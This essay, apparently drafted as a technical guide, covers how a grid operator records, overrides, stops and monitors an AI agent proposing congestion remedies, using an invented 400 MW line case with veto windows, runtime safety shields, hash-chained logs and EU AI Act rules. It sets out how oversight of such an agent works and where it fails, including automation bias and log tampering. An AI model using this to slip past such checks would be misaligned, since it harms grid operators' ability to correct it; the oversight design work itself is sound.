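The simplest way to find gaps in the records is to replay a few of the previous day's decisions every night. If a replay gives a different action from the original, engineers can look for the cause while the software that made the decision is still running. They may not be able to do this if they first replay the decision a year later, after an incident.

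### A complete record for the 400 MW line

In the invented case, the operator has to restore N-1 security by 15:00. The agent proposes option A, the busbar split, but a maintenance crew is working on the busbar coupler. The work permit is in a system that sends no data to the agent. The operator rejects the split and orders option B, the redispatch.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Decision 0417, 6 October 2026. Proposed by the agent, logged as AGENT-1 |
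| Time and data quality | Grid data from 13:40:00. Proposal on screen at 13:41:10. 19,962 of 20,000 values present, and the oldest is 40 seconds old. Data on work permits: not connected |
| Grid state | Snapshot G-1340. The line carries 320 MW of its 400 MW limit, and its neighbour carries 300 MW. If the neighbour fails, the line goes to 440 MW (110%) |
| Forecast | Forecast F-1300. Neighbour's flow between 250 and 350 MW until 17:00 |
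| Versions | Agent 3.2, load-flow program 8.1, settings C-57, screen layout 12, random seed 4417 |
| Candidates and scores | A, split the busbar: 0.81. B, redispatch 120 MW: 0.74. Wait: 0.05. Options examined: 212 |
| Limits checked | Line loading after every single failure. Highest loading: A 97%, B 95%, wait 110% |
| Limits not checked | Short-circuit currents, stability, staff availability, work permits |
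| Confidence | 88% of similar past proposals kept every line within its limit |
| Explanation as displayed | "Splitting the busbar keeps the line at 93% if its neighbour fails. It has no fuel cost. Redispatch would cost 14,400 euros." Comparison table shown below the text |
| Operator's response | 13:44:05, operator P-07. Rejected A and chose B |
| Reason | Code: information missing from the agent's data. Comment: "Crew working on the coupler until 16:00, permit W-208" |
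| Command sent | 13:45:20, by P-07. Redispatch of 120 MW from 14:30 to 16:30. Both producers confirmed by 13:49 |
| For the next shift | Do not split this busbar before the crew closes permit W-208. Check N-1 security again before the redispatch ends at 16:30 |
| Outcome, added at 14:40 | The line carries 282 MW and its neighbour 255 MW. If the neighbour fails, the line goes to 282 + 0.4 × 255 = 384 MW (96%). N-1 security restored |

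An investigator can see from the entries "not connected" and "limits not checked" that the agent had no access to information about the crew. The operator can see from the same entries, before the decision, that work permits are still a human responsibility. The 0.81 and the 88% are separate entries because the first ranks the options and the second describes past results.

The proposal stays in the record after it is rejected. Solozobov's format likewise requires both the original output and its replacement whenever someone overrides an automated decision. It also includes the time between the two, about three minutes in this case.

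### What should a reason code say?

Free text is hard to count, and a code alone is too vague to act on, so the record needs both. A code is most useful if it identifies who has to fix something. The following set would cover the situations in the earlier sections:

| Code | Example | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the agent's data | Crew on the coupler | Engineers connect the permit system |
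| Data wrong or out of date | A plant declared 0 MW and produces 70 MW | Data staff correct the source |
| Breaks a rule missing from the software | Switching order not allowed | Developers add the rule |
| Different priorities | Operator prefers to pay and avoid five switching steps | Managers review the trade-off |
| Could not check in time | Explanation too long for an urgent case | Designers change the display |

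Operators under pressure may pick whichever reason code is at the top of the list. They could choose the code later in the shift, when they have time, but hindsight may influence a reason written after the outcome is known. The software should therefore store the time the reason was entered separately from the time of the rejection.

An operator can also reject one part of the agent's case. In an example from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), software diagnosing a fault in an air-handling unit ranks a sensor fault, with a score of 0.91, above a faulty damper linkage, at 0.84. A human reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor fault and adds evidence that replacing the sensor did not help. The sensor fault's score falls to −1.02, the linkage's stays at 0.84, and the reviewer authorises the linkage diagnosis instead. In the grid example, the operator could reject the assumption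 that the coupler is available. The software could then remove every other option that uses the coupler, which it could not do after a plain "no" to option A.

Accepted proposals need to be recorded too, so that rejections can be compared with the total. Forty rejections a month would be alarming if an agent made 50 proposals, but reassuring if it made 4,000. Mylonas and colleagues also log approval requests that expire unanswered separately from those the operator rejects, because a lack of response is not a rejection.

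### How much storage does this take?

Storing the grid state is cheap. If a snapshot contains 20,000 values of 8 bytes each, it takes 160,000 bytes. One every five minutes makes 288 a day:

20,000 × 8 × 288 = 46 million bytes a day, or about 46 MB

Over a year this comes to about 17 GB, which fits on a memory stick. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, recommends logs that nobody can alter, with redundant entries for the same event. Even three full copies would need only about 50 GB a year.

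The simulation results are much larger. If the software tests 25 options against 1,000 possible failures every five minutes, and stores the loading of 1,000 lines for each combination at 8 bytes per value, each run would take 200 MB. A year of runs would take about 21,000 GB.

Exact replay avoids most of this storage. If engineers can recalculate the full results from the snapshot, the record needs only the highest loadings for each option. If they cannot, they have to either store everything or lose the detail. Solozobov suggests full records for risky decisions and shorter ones for the rest. On a grid, however, nobody can tell in advance which routine decisions an investigator will ask about, so it makes sense to keep every snapshot and save the full simulation results only for rejected proposals and periods with alarms. How long the TSO must keep these records depends partly on the law.

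### What can an agent learn from overrides?

A rejection tells developers that an expert judged a proposal wrong, but not what the proposed action would have done, because it was never taken. The record for the 400 MW line shows that redispatch left the line at 96%. To estimate what a busbar split would have done at 14:40, developers have to simulate it from the stored snapshot and the demand that followed.

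The simulation would be misleading here because the simulator has no more information about the maintenance crew than the agent had. The busbar split would come out at about 93% with no fuel cost, and a developer relying on that result would conclude that the operator wasted 14,400 euros. The simulation has to include the permit for the comparison to be valid, and the developer knows this only because the operator wrote down the reason.

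Even the outcome of the action the operator chose is hard to interpret, because the neighbouring line probably did not fail that afternoon, in which case waiting would also have ended well. Developers should therefore judge the decision by the N-1 calculation with measured flows, as they would for calibration, rather than by whether a blackout followed.

Retraining an agent on operators' rejections can also go wrong if its inputs don't include the reason for them. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard model for agents that see only part of a situation, the partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the true state from the observation the agent receives. Here, the true state depends on whether the crew is present, but the observation is the same either way. Suppose a crew is present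 on one day in 20 and the busbar split is right on the other 19. An agent retrained on the rejections without permit data may learn to avoid the split on all 20 days. More training on the same inputs cannot fix this, so permit data must be added to them.

Operators also make mistakes, which an agent can copy. Suppose an agent makes 900 right proposals and 100 wrong ones. The operators reject 60 of the wrong ones and, out of habit or haste, 45 of the right ones.

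| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong proposals | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The operators made the right decision in 915 of 1,000 cases, but 45 of their 105 rejections (43%) were of good proposals. If developers train the agent to avoid everything that operators rejected, it will learn the wrong lesson from nearly half of those rejections. The 40 wrong proposals that operators accepted also do harm, because the training data will label them as good. As the agent improves, mistaken rejections will make up a larger share of all rejections, because there will be fewer wrong proposals to reject.

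Developers can reduce this bias by having experienced engineers grade a sample of accepted and rejected proposals without knowing what the operator decided. Mylonas and colleagues used a similar method for answers that their software could not grade. Two of them judged each answer independently, without knowing which version of the system had produced it. The draft ISO/IEC 24970 also calls for safeguards against biased or wrong data in systems that keep learning, according to VDE. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, the example record marks the reviewer's correction as pending, so it does not immediately become a precedent. A grid agent could handle overrides the same way, with retraining only after a review and a test on cases it has not seen.

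Some overrides do not call for retraining. Engineers can fix the problem by connecting the permit system or adding a missing rule, then check the change by replaying the old decision.

### Tampering

After a blackout, the operator, the TSO and the agent's supplier may all have reasons to want a different record. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Each record includes the hash of the previous one:

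hashₙ = H(recordₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone changes record 417, its hash no longer matches the one in record 418. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash. Someone with full control of the computer could do this, so a copy of the latest hash must be stored elsewhere, for instance with an auditor. Solozobov notes that an older secure-logging scheme protects entries from before a break-in but cannot prevent an intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards.

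Outcomes arrive after the software has sealed the record, so Solozobov's format adds them as new entries linked to the original. The 14:40 entry for the 400 MW line would be one of these. He also cites a medical system that took about 3 milliseconds to verify each event, which is negligible for an agent that decides every five minutes.

A hash cannot show that an entry was true when it was made, which is one reason not to let an agent write its own log. In the prototype by Mylonas and colleagues, a separate software layer writes the log, and the language model cannot bypass that layer. The team tested the safety rules against this log rather than the model's account of what it had done. A run with missing or contradictory entries could not pass.

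### Confidential grid data

A complete set of records would be valuable to an attacker because it includes the layout of the grid and, for every five-minute interval, the single failures that would cause the most trouble. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place is risky because attackers can use it to plan more damaging attacks.

CISA recommends encryption, access controls, and logs of who takes data out. It prefers designs where the control system sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. If data must go to an office network, it should pass in one direction only. According to VDE, the draft ISO/IEC 24970 lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and delete them later.

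These precautions make it harder to improve the agent, because a supplier who receives only summaries cannot replay a decision. The TSO can let the supplier's engineers work on its premises, which costs more but keeps the snapshots in-house.

### Monitoring of staff

Reaction times, rejected proposals and written reasons also describe the people in the control room. A manager could use them to rank operators by speed or by how often they disagree with the agent. Operators who expect this may accept proposals they doubt, or pick the reason code least likely to lead to questions. The records would then be less useful for safety and training.

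Solozobov's format replaces names with pseudonyms by default, and the draft ISO/IEC 24970 includes user identities only where privacy rules permit. Pseudonyms give weak protection in a control room because so few people work each shift that anyone with the roster can probably work out who P-07 was at 13:44. The TSO would also need a rule, agreed with its staff, that limits who may link records to names and for what purpose. The rule would allow this for an investigation after an incident but not for a yearly performance review.

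Privacy law may also require the TSO to delete personal data, but deleting a record breaks a hash chain. One solution is to keep the list that links pseudonyms to names outside the chain. The TSO can then delete a name without breaking the chain, although this achieves little if the roster still shows who was on duty.

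## How should an operator's override work?

An operator overrides an agent by rejecting, changing, interrupting or replacing its action. Besides providing a "reject" button, the TSO has to decide what happens when nobody presses it and what condition the grid is in when somebody does.

### Five forms of override

| Form | What the operator does | If the operator then does nothing | State of the grid |
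|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Confirms or rejects a proposal | The agent does not act | Unchanged, with the original problem still there |
| Veto window | Stops an announced action before it starts | The agent acts when the window closes | Changed as announced |
| Changing or constraining the plan | Edits the action, or rules something out | The agent waits for confirmation of the new plan | Unchanged until then |
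| Taking over | Controls a task or an area directly | Nobody acts | As it was at the handover, with earlier actions still running |
| Stopping the agent | Blocks all its commands | Automatic protection still works, but nobody relieves congestion | As the last completed step left it |

Approval is the closest to how congestion is managed now, since TenneT's operators decide on every switching plan themselves. In the prototype by Fuxjäger and colleagues, after an operator confirms an action, the software checks the new grid state and searches again if a limit is still at risk.

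If the operator doesn't respond, a proposed action that needs approval doesn't happen, while one with a veto window goes ahead when the window closes. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical 400 MW line is on the phone when the agent proposes the busbar split. If the split needs approval, the grid stays as it is. It still breaks the N-1 rule, but no line is overloaded and supply continues. If a line were already overloaded, protection equipment could disconnect it before the operator responded.

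With a veto window, the agent would relieve the overload on time. But it would also try to open the coupler on the afternoon when a crew was working there and the permit system sent the agent no data. A veto window therefore suits actions that are easy to undo and whose dangers appear in the agent's own data. Approval is safer when the operator may have information that the agent lacks.

An operator may want only part of a plan. If the operator cuts the redispatch in option B from 120 to 60 MW, the flow after the neighbour's failure falls by 30 MW to 410 MW, or 102.5% of the limit. The edited plan costs half as much but still breaks the N-1 rule, so the software should simulate edited plans before asking the operator to confirm them. A constraint such as "do not use this coupler" also needs an end time. Otherwise, forgotten constraints would build up until the agent had few useful actions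 left.

When an operator takes over from the agent, a task can go undone because the agent has stopped and the operator may not realise what it was handling. In their 2020 design for an assistant, Marot and colleagues insist on making clear who is in charge. At the handover, the display should list the actions under way and those due later, such as a redispatch that ends at 16:30. The agent should get control back only when the operator returns it, because an automatic return after, say, half an hour could interrupt the operator's switching.

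An operator stops the agent when they no longer trust the software at all. The stop has to work even if the agent has crashed or an attacker controls it, so it should block the agent's commands where they enter the control system.

Stopping the agent partway through an action can mislead the operator. During the first four of option A's five steps, the coupler still joins the busbars, so the flows barely change. An operator who stops the agent after step four might think the problem is mostly solved, but the line would still go to 110% if its neighbour failed. All the relief comes from the fifth step, which opens the coupler and splits the busbars. Stopping the agent after that step does not undo the split.

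Stopping a redispatch partway is riskier. If one plant has already cut its output by 120 MW and the other has not yet raised its own, stopping leaves the grid 120 MW short, and balancing reserves have to fill the gap. The stop command should therefore show which steps are complete and let the operator finish or reverse paired actions.

The TSO also has to plan how the grid will run without the agent. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends specifying this fallback in advance. The fallback starts with cautious redispatch, then moves to automatic protection and, as a last resort, controlled load shedding, which cuts power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

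### How long can a veto window last?

Suppose a line can stay overloaded for 15 minutes before protection equipment disconnects it. Switching takes 4 minutes, and the TSO keeps 3 minutes in reserve in case a switch fails or someone has to repeat a step. The time left for the human decision is:

15 − 4 − 3 = 8 minutes

This is a maximum, because the time is counted from the start of the overload. If the software takes a minute to detect the problem and prepare options, the operator has 7 minutes left.

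A veto in the last of those minutes would also leave no time for another action. Suppose the operator needs 3 minutes to choose a different switching action, which also takes 4 minutes to carry out. To keep the 3-minute reserve, the veto window has to close after 15 − 3 − 4 − 3 = 5 minutes. Redispatch that takes 45 minutes would be too slow, so for a real overload the software should prepare a second switching plan before it announces the first.

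An operator can judge a prepared plan in eight minutes but probably can't work out a new one. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an operator ideally has 35 minutes' warning to study a problem and make an informed decision, and treats a warning in the last 10 minutes before a blackout as too late for a study.

Several requests can also arrive together. If two announcements appear at once, each with an 8-minute window, and each takes 5 minutes to check, the operator will finish the second check two minutes late, and the default will already have taken effect. Marot and colleagues give an example from 2020 in which an operator at 7:00 sees two forecast problems in different areas. The problem expected at 9:00 has three possible remedies. The one expected at 8:30 has only one, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether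 to start it. Software should therefore sort requests by decision deadline, which may not match the order in which the problems will occur.

The same paper recommends that an assistant interrupt less often in tense situations, use fewer words and be easy to dismiss quickly. A veto that needs three menus would use up part of the 8 minutes, and the operator can enter the reason code later.

### Events that are too fast for a veto

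A special protection scheme detects particular dangerous conditions and responds with actions that engineers chose beforehand, such as disconnecting a generator. *Special Report for SC D2* (Villasanti, Hong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a paper on a large Brazilian scheme that acts in about 40 milliseconds. The report was prepared for the 2026 session of CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. Eight minutes is 12,000 times as long as the scheme takes to act, and even a one-second veto would be useless.

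People still control such a scheme, but they have to do it in advance. Engineers decide which conditions trigger it, which equipment it may use and how large its response may be. The operator can then decide whether to have it active on a given day.

An agent could work within similar limits. For the 400 MW line, the operator might allow software to cut a wind farm's output by up to 120 MW if the neighbouring line fails. If each megawatt cut reduced the flow on the 400 MW line by 0.5 MW, as in option B, the full cut would bring the flow from 440 to 380 MW. The operator could examine this rule and its effect on balancing reserves at a quiet moment. When the neighbouring line failed, the software would act at once, and the operator could reverse the cut later.

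Control rooms already divide work this way. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that automatic systems adjust generation, reconnect lines after brief faults and run special protection schemes. Operators in most control centres still plan and carry out switching, and step in during emergencies.

### When does an override pay?

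Operators reject some correct proposals along with wrong ones. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases, and the operator rejects 60% of its wrong proposals and 10% of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the operator rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones.

Let W be the cost of carrying out a wrong action and N the cost of a needless rejection. Compared with letting the agent do everything, the overrides save 30 × W and cost 95 × N, so they pay if:

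W ÷ N > 95 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.2

If needlessly rejecting the busbar split costs 14,400 euros in redispatch, overrides are worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than 45,600 euros on average. A wrong busbar split that overloads a line could easily cost more. A slightly inefficient choice of balancing offers probably would not, which supports Swissgrid's decision to let its Optimizer activate offers without confirmation.

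If wrong actions are expensive enough, the TSO would do better to reject every proposal, which amounts to switching the agent off. The operator in this example accepts 20 wrong proposals and 855 right ones, so rejecting those as well would lower the total cost if W were more than about 43 times N (855 ÷ 20). The operator's judgment is therefore worth having when a wrong action costs between 3.2 and 43 times as much as a needless rejection.

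| Operator | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Range of W ÷ N in which overrides pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart | 10% | 10% | None |
| Original example | 60% | 10% | 3.2 to 43 |
| Better at telling them apart | 80% | 5% | 1.2 to 90 |

An operator who rejects 10% of proposals, whether right or wrong, adds no value. Below a ratio of 19, it would be better to let the agent act every time, and above 19 it would be better to switch it off. Overrides have value only because operators reject wrong proposals more often than right ones, and an explanation improves overrides only if it increases that difference.

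An explanation that only made operators more suspicious might raise their rejection rate to 75% for wrong proposals and 20% for right ones. They would then catch 7.5 more wrong proposals per 1,000 and reject 95 more right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong action is at least 12.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection, and in that case the TSO could just tell operators to reject more when in doubt. An explanation that makes operators accept everything more readily would reduce needless rejections but let more wrong proposals through. Higher acceptance or reported trust is therefore not evidence that an explanation works.

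The calculation assumes that rejecting a wrong proposal avoids its whole cost, which is true only if the operator's alternative is sound. It also leaves out the time spent checking. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 proposals takes more than 33 hours.

Overrides become harder to justify as the agent improves. If it is wrong in 1% of cases and the operator's rejection rates stay the same, the operator rejects 6 wrong proposals and 99 right ones in every 1,000. The minimum cost ratio rises from 3.2 to 16.5. It would help if the operator could concentrate on the proposals the agent is most likely to get wrong instead of checking them all equally closely.

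### Alarms before the agent fails

The 2021 L2RPN competition tested whether agents could predict when their own actions would fail. The agents ran a simulated grid by themselves but could send an alarm when they predicted such a failure. They had to specify one of three areas of the grid in each alarm.

An agent that sounded the alarm constantly would be useless, so Marot and colleagues gave the simulated operator an attention budget. Each alarm used 1 unit of the budget, which could hold at most 3 units and recovered by 1.5 units a day. An agent that used up the budget had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm.

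An alarm counted if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid collapsed, and 35 minutes was ideal. The published scores fit this formula:

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) ÷ 25)²] × area factor

The article prints the formula without the square, but its results match only the squared version. The area factor was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm 20 minutes before the collapse therefore scored 64 if it named the right area and about 43 if it named the wrong one. A collapse without a valid alarm scored −200, while an agent that avoided collapse scored 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and operating costs the other 70%.

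The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 week-long test scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of its 8. Many of the missed failures came soon after the simulated opponent disconnected an important line, and the agents warned too late. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, so an operator who relied on them would usually have started looking in the wrong place. Guessing among the three areas would have been right about three times.

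The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day on average, or roughly 80 alarms for 8 failures over the time it kept the grid running. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a failure may have been reasonable warnings about problems the agent then solved, but to the operator they would have looked like false alarms.

The winner's fairly simple method searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none relieved the overload. The runner-up, which used rules and a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, reacted to more overloads. It lacked the budget for another alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

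Marot and colleagues also tested an alarm rule on 24 month-long scenarios with two agents, neither of which completed any scenario. One agent took no action, and the other was an advanced agent that simulated many remedies. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios with the inactive agent but in only 10 with the advanced one. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The advanced agent's failures were harder to predict because it solved the obvious problems and failed for more complicated reasons.

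No operators took part in the competition, and a real person's attention does not recover at 1.5 units a day. But the results show that running a grid well and recognising one's own limits are separate abilities, so developers have to test both.

### Safety shields

A runtime safety shield is software that checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks any that would break a limit. It works without an operator, so it can act when a veto window would be too slow. Malik combines a shield with a learned policy in the 2026 preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*.

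At each step, the policy proposes an action and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. The action goes through only if:

highest predicted line loading ≤ limit

The limit is 100% in the main description and 98% in the appendix. After blocking a proposal, the shield in the main description picks the action that changes the proposal least from a short list of safer ones, while the shield in the appendix does nothing.

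Replacing the agent's action with no action is safe if the grid was fine before, but if the agent was trying to relieve an overload, the overload remains.

Malik tested the system on the 14-substation grid by forcing a line out of service. Each test could last 200 steps.

| | Average steps survived | Average highest line loading | Average blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
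| The same kind of policy with a shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level system with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The two-level system chooses from a short list of relatively safe actions, so the shield rarely had to intervene. Shielding the ordinary policy helped a lot, but the average peak loading was still above the limit. A shield can stop the agent from making things worse but cannot prevent overloads from a line failure.

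On a larger grid that the agents had not seen in training, the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps without a shield. The combined system also survived all 200, and its highest loading was almost the same (87% against 88%), although the shield blocked an average of 12.4 actions. This result gives little reason to think that the shield prevented any failures. The test also covered less than 17 hours, at five minutes a step.

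A more basic limitation is that the shield checks line loading only one step ahead, with the equipment then in service. The 400 MW line carries only 320 MW, so an action could pass this check even if it left the line to reach 110% loading when its neighbour failed. A shield for a real TSO would also have to simulate single failures, and probably simulate further ahead. Malik also lists longer simulations as future work, since some overloads develop slowly.

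When a shield blocks an action, the operator needs to know which action it blocked, which limit the action would have broken, and what the software did instead. The operator also needs to know whether the original problem is still there and how long remains to solve it. In the invented case, suppose the N-1 deadline is 15:00 and the simulation shows that a busbar split would overload another line. A useful message would be:

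*"Busbar split blocked at 13:41. It would load line 7 to 104%. No other action taken. The 400 MW line still goes to 110% if its neighbour fails. Redispatch can solve this if it starts by 14:15."*

"Unsafe action prevented" would be true, but it might reassure the operator while the grid was still breaking the N-1 rule.

Not every block needs a message like this. In the stress test, the shield on the ordinary policy intervened about once every seven steps, or roughly every half hour. At that rate, messages would use up the attention budget from the alarm competition before the end of an operator's first shift. The software could log routine blocks and alert the operator only when the original problem remains unsolved or when blocks become unusually frequent, which suggests that the agent is in a situation it did not learn to handle.

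The TSO also has to decide whether the shield applies to the operator's own commands. Operators sometimes accept N-1 loadings above 100% for a short time, and a strict shield could block a sensible action during an emergency. A better design would warn operators and let them continue, while strictly enforcing the limit for the agent.

### The ironies of automation

All these designs except the shield and preset limits rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people with the cases it cannot handle, which are usually the hardest. People then need more skill than before but have fewer chances to practise.

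Marot and colleagues base their warning about lost skills on Bainbridge's argument, and they point out that she used power grids as an opening example. RTE's operators know their part of the grid in detail because they work with it every day, and persuasive recommendations could replace that work.

Marot, Kelly and colleagues expect the operator's real-time work to shrink in this way, probably until all that remains is managing outages in which equipment does not reconnect automatically. They describe these as very rare, comparable to dispatching power plants by hand when the automatic system fails. An operator might go months without such a case and then have to handle one in minutes.

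A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automatic system proposes without checking it enough. Marot and colleagues use psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People usually accept their first intuition without much thought, which works well in familiar situations. A good agent's answers are similar to intuitions in that they are quick and nearly always right, so an operator may accept them just as easily.

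Rare errors make this worse. Suppose an agent makes 10 proposals a shift and an operator works 200 shifts a year. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the operator sees two errors in 2,000 proposals a year, and is unlikely to check all of them with full attention.

If habit leads the operator to reject only 20% of wrong proposals instead of 60%, while needless rejections stay at 10%, the minimum cost ratio in the earlier example rises from 3.2 to 9.5. The operator then provides much less protection, despite still being formally a safeguard.

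Engineers in the industry recognise the risk of over-reliance and automation bias in critical grid operations. CIGRE's *Discussion Meeting Summary* (2026) connects human oversight with the need to avoid both, but it contains no measurements. Experiments in other fields have measured how people rely on automated advice.

### Keeping operators in practice

If Bainbridge is right, TSOs can still use automation, but they have to replace the practice it takes away from operators. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and solving some problems by hand. They also want the assistant to report how the grid changed after each action, because operators often get little feedback on what their decisions led to.

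Manual work on quiet days keeps up routine skills but gives no experience of emergencies, which simulators can provide. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises a training method that combines a simulator of steady operation with one that shows the fast changes after a disturbance. Trainees apply their procedures while the simulated grid reacts. According to the same report, simulator-based preparation was important when Great Britain's system operators managed Storm Éowyn.

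Training with an agent should include wrong proposals that look convincing. If trainers plant 50 errors among several hundred proposals over a year, each operator gets far more practice at finding errors than in real work. The trainers can also measure how often operators reject wrong and right proposals, which gives the TSO its own figures for the cost calculation. These figures are probably optimistic, because operators may be more alert in a simulator than on a night shift.

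Early alarms also help with the problem Bainbridge described, because they give an operator time to get back into the details before taking over. The competition results suggest that agents are not yet good enough at this for a TSO to depend on their alarms and reduce supervision, since the chance of a warning was only 63% and the warnings were usually about the wrong area.

### Giving the agent authority in stages

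A TSO can also rely less on the backstop by increasing the agent's authority gradually. Railways grade automation on a scale from manual driving without automatic protection to trains with no staff on board. Marot and colleagues compare this scale with grid operation and prefer a level near the middle, semi-automatic operation with an assistant that works closely with the operator. They suggest starting with routine tasks that take time but add little value, so that operators can get to know the assistant while mistakes are less serious.

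The AI4REALNET project's three modes could also serve as stages. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes the middle mode as "co-learning" between people and AI. If operators use that stage to learn where the agent tends to go wrong, they will be better prepared to supervise it.

Moving to the next stage should require evidence. In *Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Grid Control* (2026), a CIGRE paper, Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues propose a process with three stages: specifying the requirements, developing the system offline, and operating it online under supervision. They develop criteria that allow or prohibit each transition. They illustrate the proposal with an AI system that chooses settings for protection equipment, and a congestion agent would need its own criteria.

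One criterion could be the agent's error rate, measured while it makes proposals that nobody carries out. If an agent makes n independent proposals without an error, the TSO can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. At 10 proposals a day, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct proposals in a row, or one month, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or ten months.

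Proposals made five minutes apart are not really independent, and a calm month provides little evidence about performance in storms. The test therefore has to include difficult situations, using replays of past disturbances if necessary. For the designs in this section, the TSO might also require that operators can stop the agent at any step of an action, that the shield checks single failures, and that operators detect a minimum share of planted errors in the simulator.

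The agent's authority can also vary by action within a stage. It might reverse its own earlier switching with only a veto window, but need approval for a busbar split it has never used or for redispatch above a certain cost. If measurements are missing or a storm goes beyond the conditions in the test, the agent could need approval for every action until conditions return to normal. This would increase the operators' workload at the worst time, so the TSO would have to check that enough staff are on duty before relying on this rule.

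An agent should be able to lose authority as well as gain it. A rise in blocked actions or justified rejections would be a reason to move it back a stage. Retraining would be another, because the old version of the agent made the 3,000 correct proposals, and the new one may fail in different situations.

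## What do AI law and grid reliability rules require?

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logging and human oversight for grid AI, but only for high-risk systems. It is debatable whether a tool that only proposes remedies for congestion counts as high-risk. In North America, no binding rule appears to deal specifically with AI in control rooms. Companies there work under general reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

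### When is grid AI high-risk?

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if Annex III lists its use. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's help page *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these uses are listed because a failure could put lives and health at risk and disrupt society and the economy.

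The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component qualifies if it meets either of these tests:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines the system's purpose. The Omnibus excludes AI that handles only the non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

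The European Commission published its interpretation, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), in May, before the new definition became law. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft treats an AI system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must also be a "critical entity" designated by its government under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another.

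### Why is an advisory congestion tool hard to classify?

The European Commission's help page gives an example similar to a congestion tool. An AI system warns the control centre of a likely outage, and the operator can then switch loads to prevent it. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk, because it doesn't act by itself and is only one precaution among several. A false warning would not cause an outage.

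By contrast, the page lists an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as power load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. But it also lists anomaly detection as out of scope when a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds to the information for a decision. This distinction is hard to apply because a system that supports decisions normally has a person checking its output. A congestion tool resembles both examples, since it supports decisions about how power flows through the grid and its user checks the result.

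The reasoning about false warnings also does not apply well to a tool that proposes actions, because a wrong switching plan can overload a line, while a false warning may only waste an operator's time. Suppose the tool reports a loading of 93% for option A in the invented 400 MW case, when the true loading after the neighbour's failure is 103%. An operator who runs the plan through a separate load-flow program will find the error. If the tool supplies the only figures on the screen, the operator may split the busbar and believe that the grid meets the N-1 rule.

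Even then, the neighbour would have to fail and the operator would have to miss the resulting overload before protection equipment disconnected the line. The draft guidelines seem to require a more direct link to harm. In another of the Commission's examples, a system that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk, even though a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, because the link is too indirect.

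A provider might also describe the same tool as one that "finds cheaper alternatives to redispatch", which sounds like optimisation, or one that "restores N-1 security", which sounds like preventing harm. Option A does both. The test based on failure applies whatever the stated purpose is, which limits how much a provider can gain by its choice of words.

Some lawyers interpreted the category more broadly before the Omnibus. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026* describes AI as a safety component if its failure could physically damage infrastructure. A congestion tool could meet that description fairly easily.

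Under the Commission's draft interpretation, a purely advisory tool such as GridOptions is probably not high-risk, especially if operators check its plans with separate software. An agent that switches lines by itself to prevent overloads is much more likely to be high-risk, because its mistakes can affect the grid before a person checks them. A TSO that expects to move from advice to supervised autonomous control would therefore benefit from building the logs and controls from the start.

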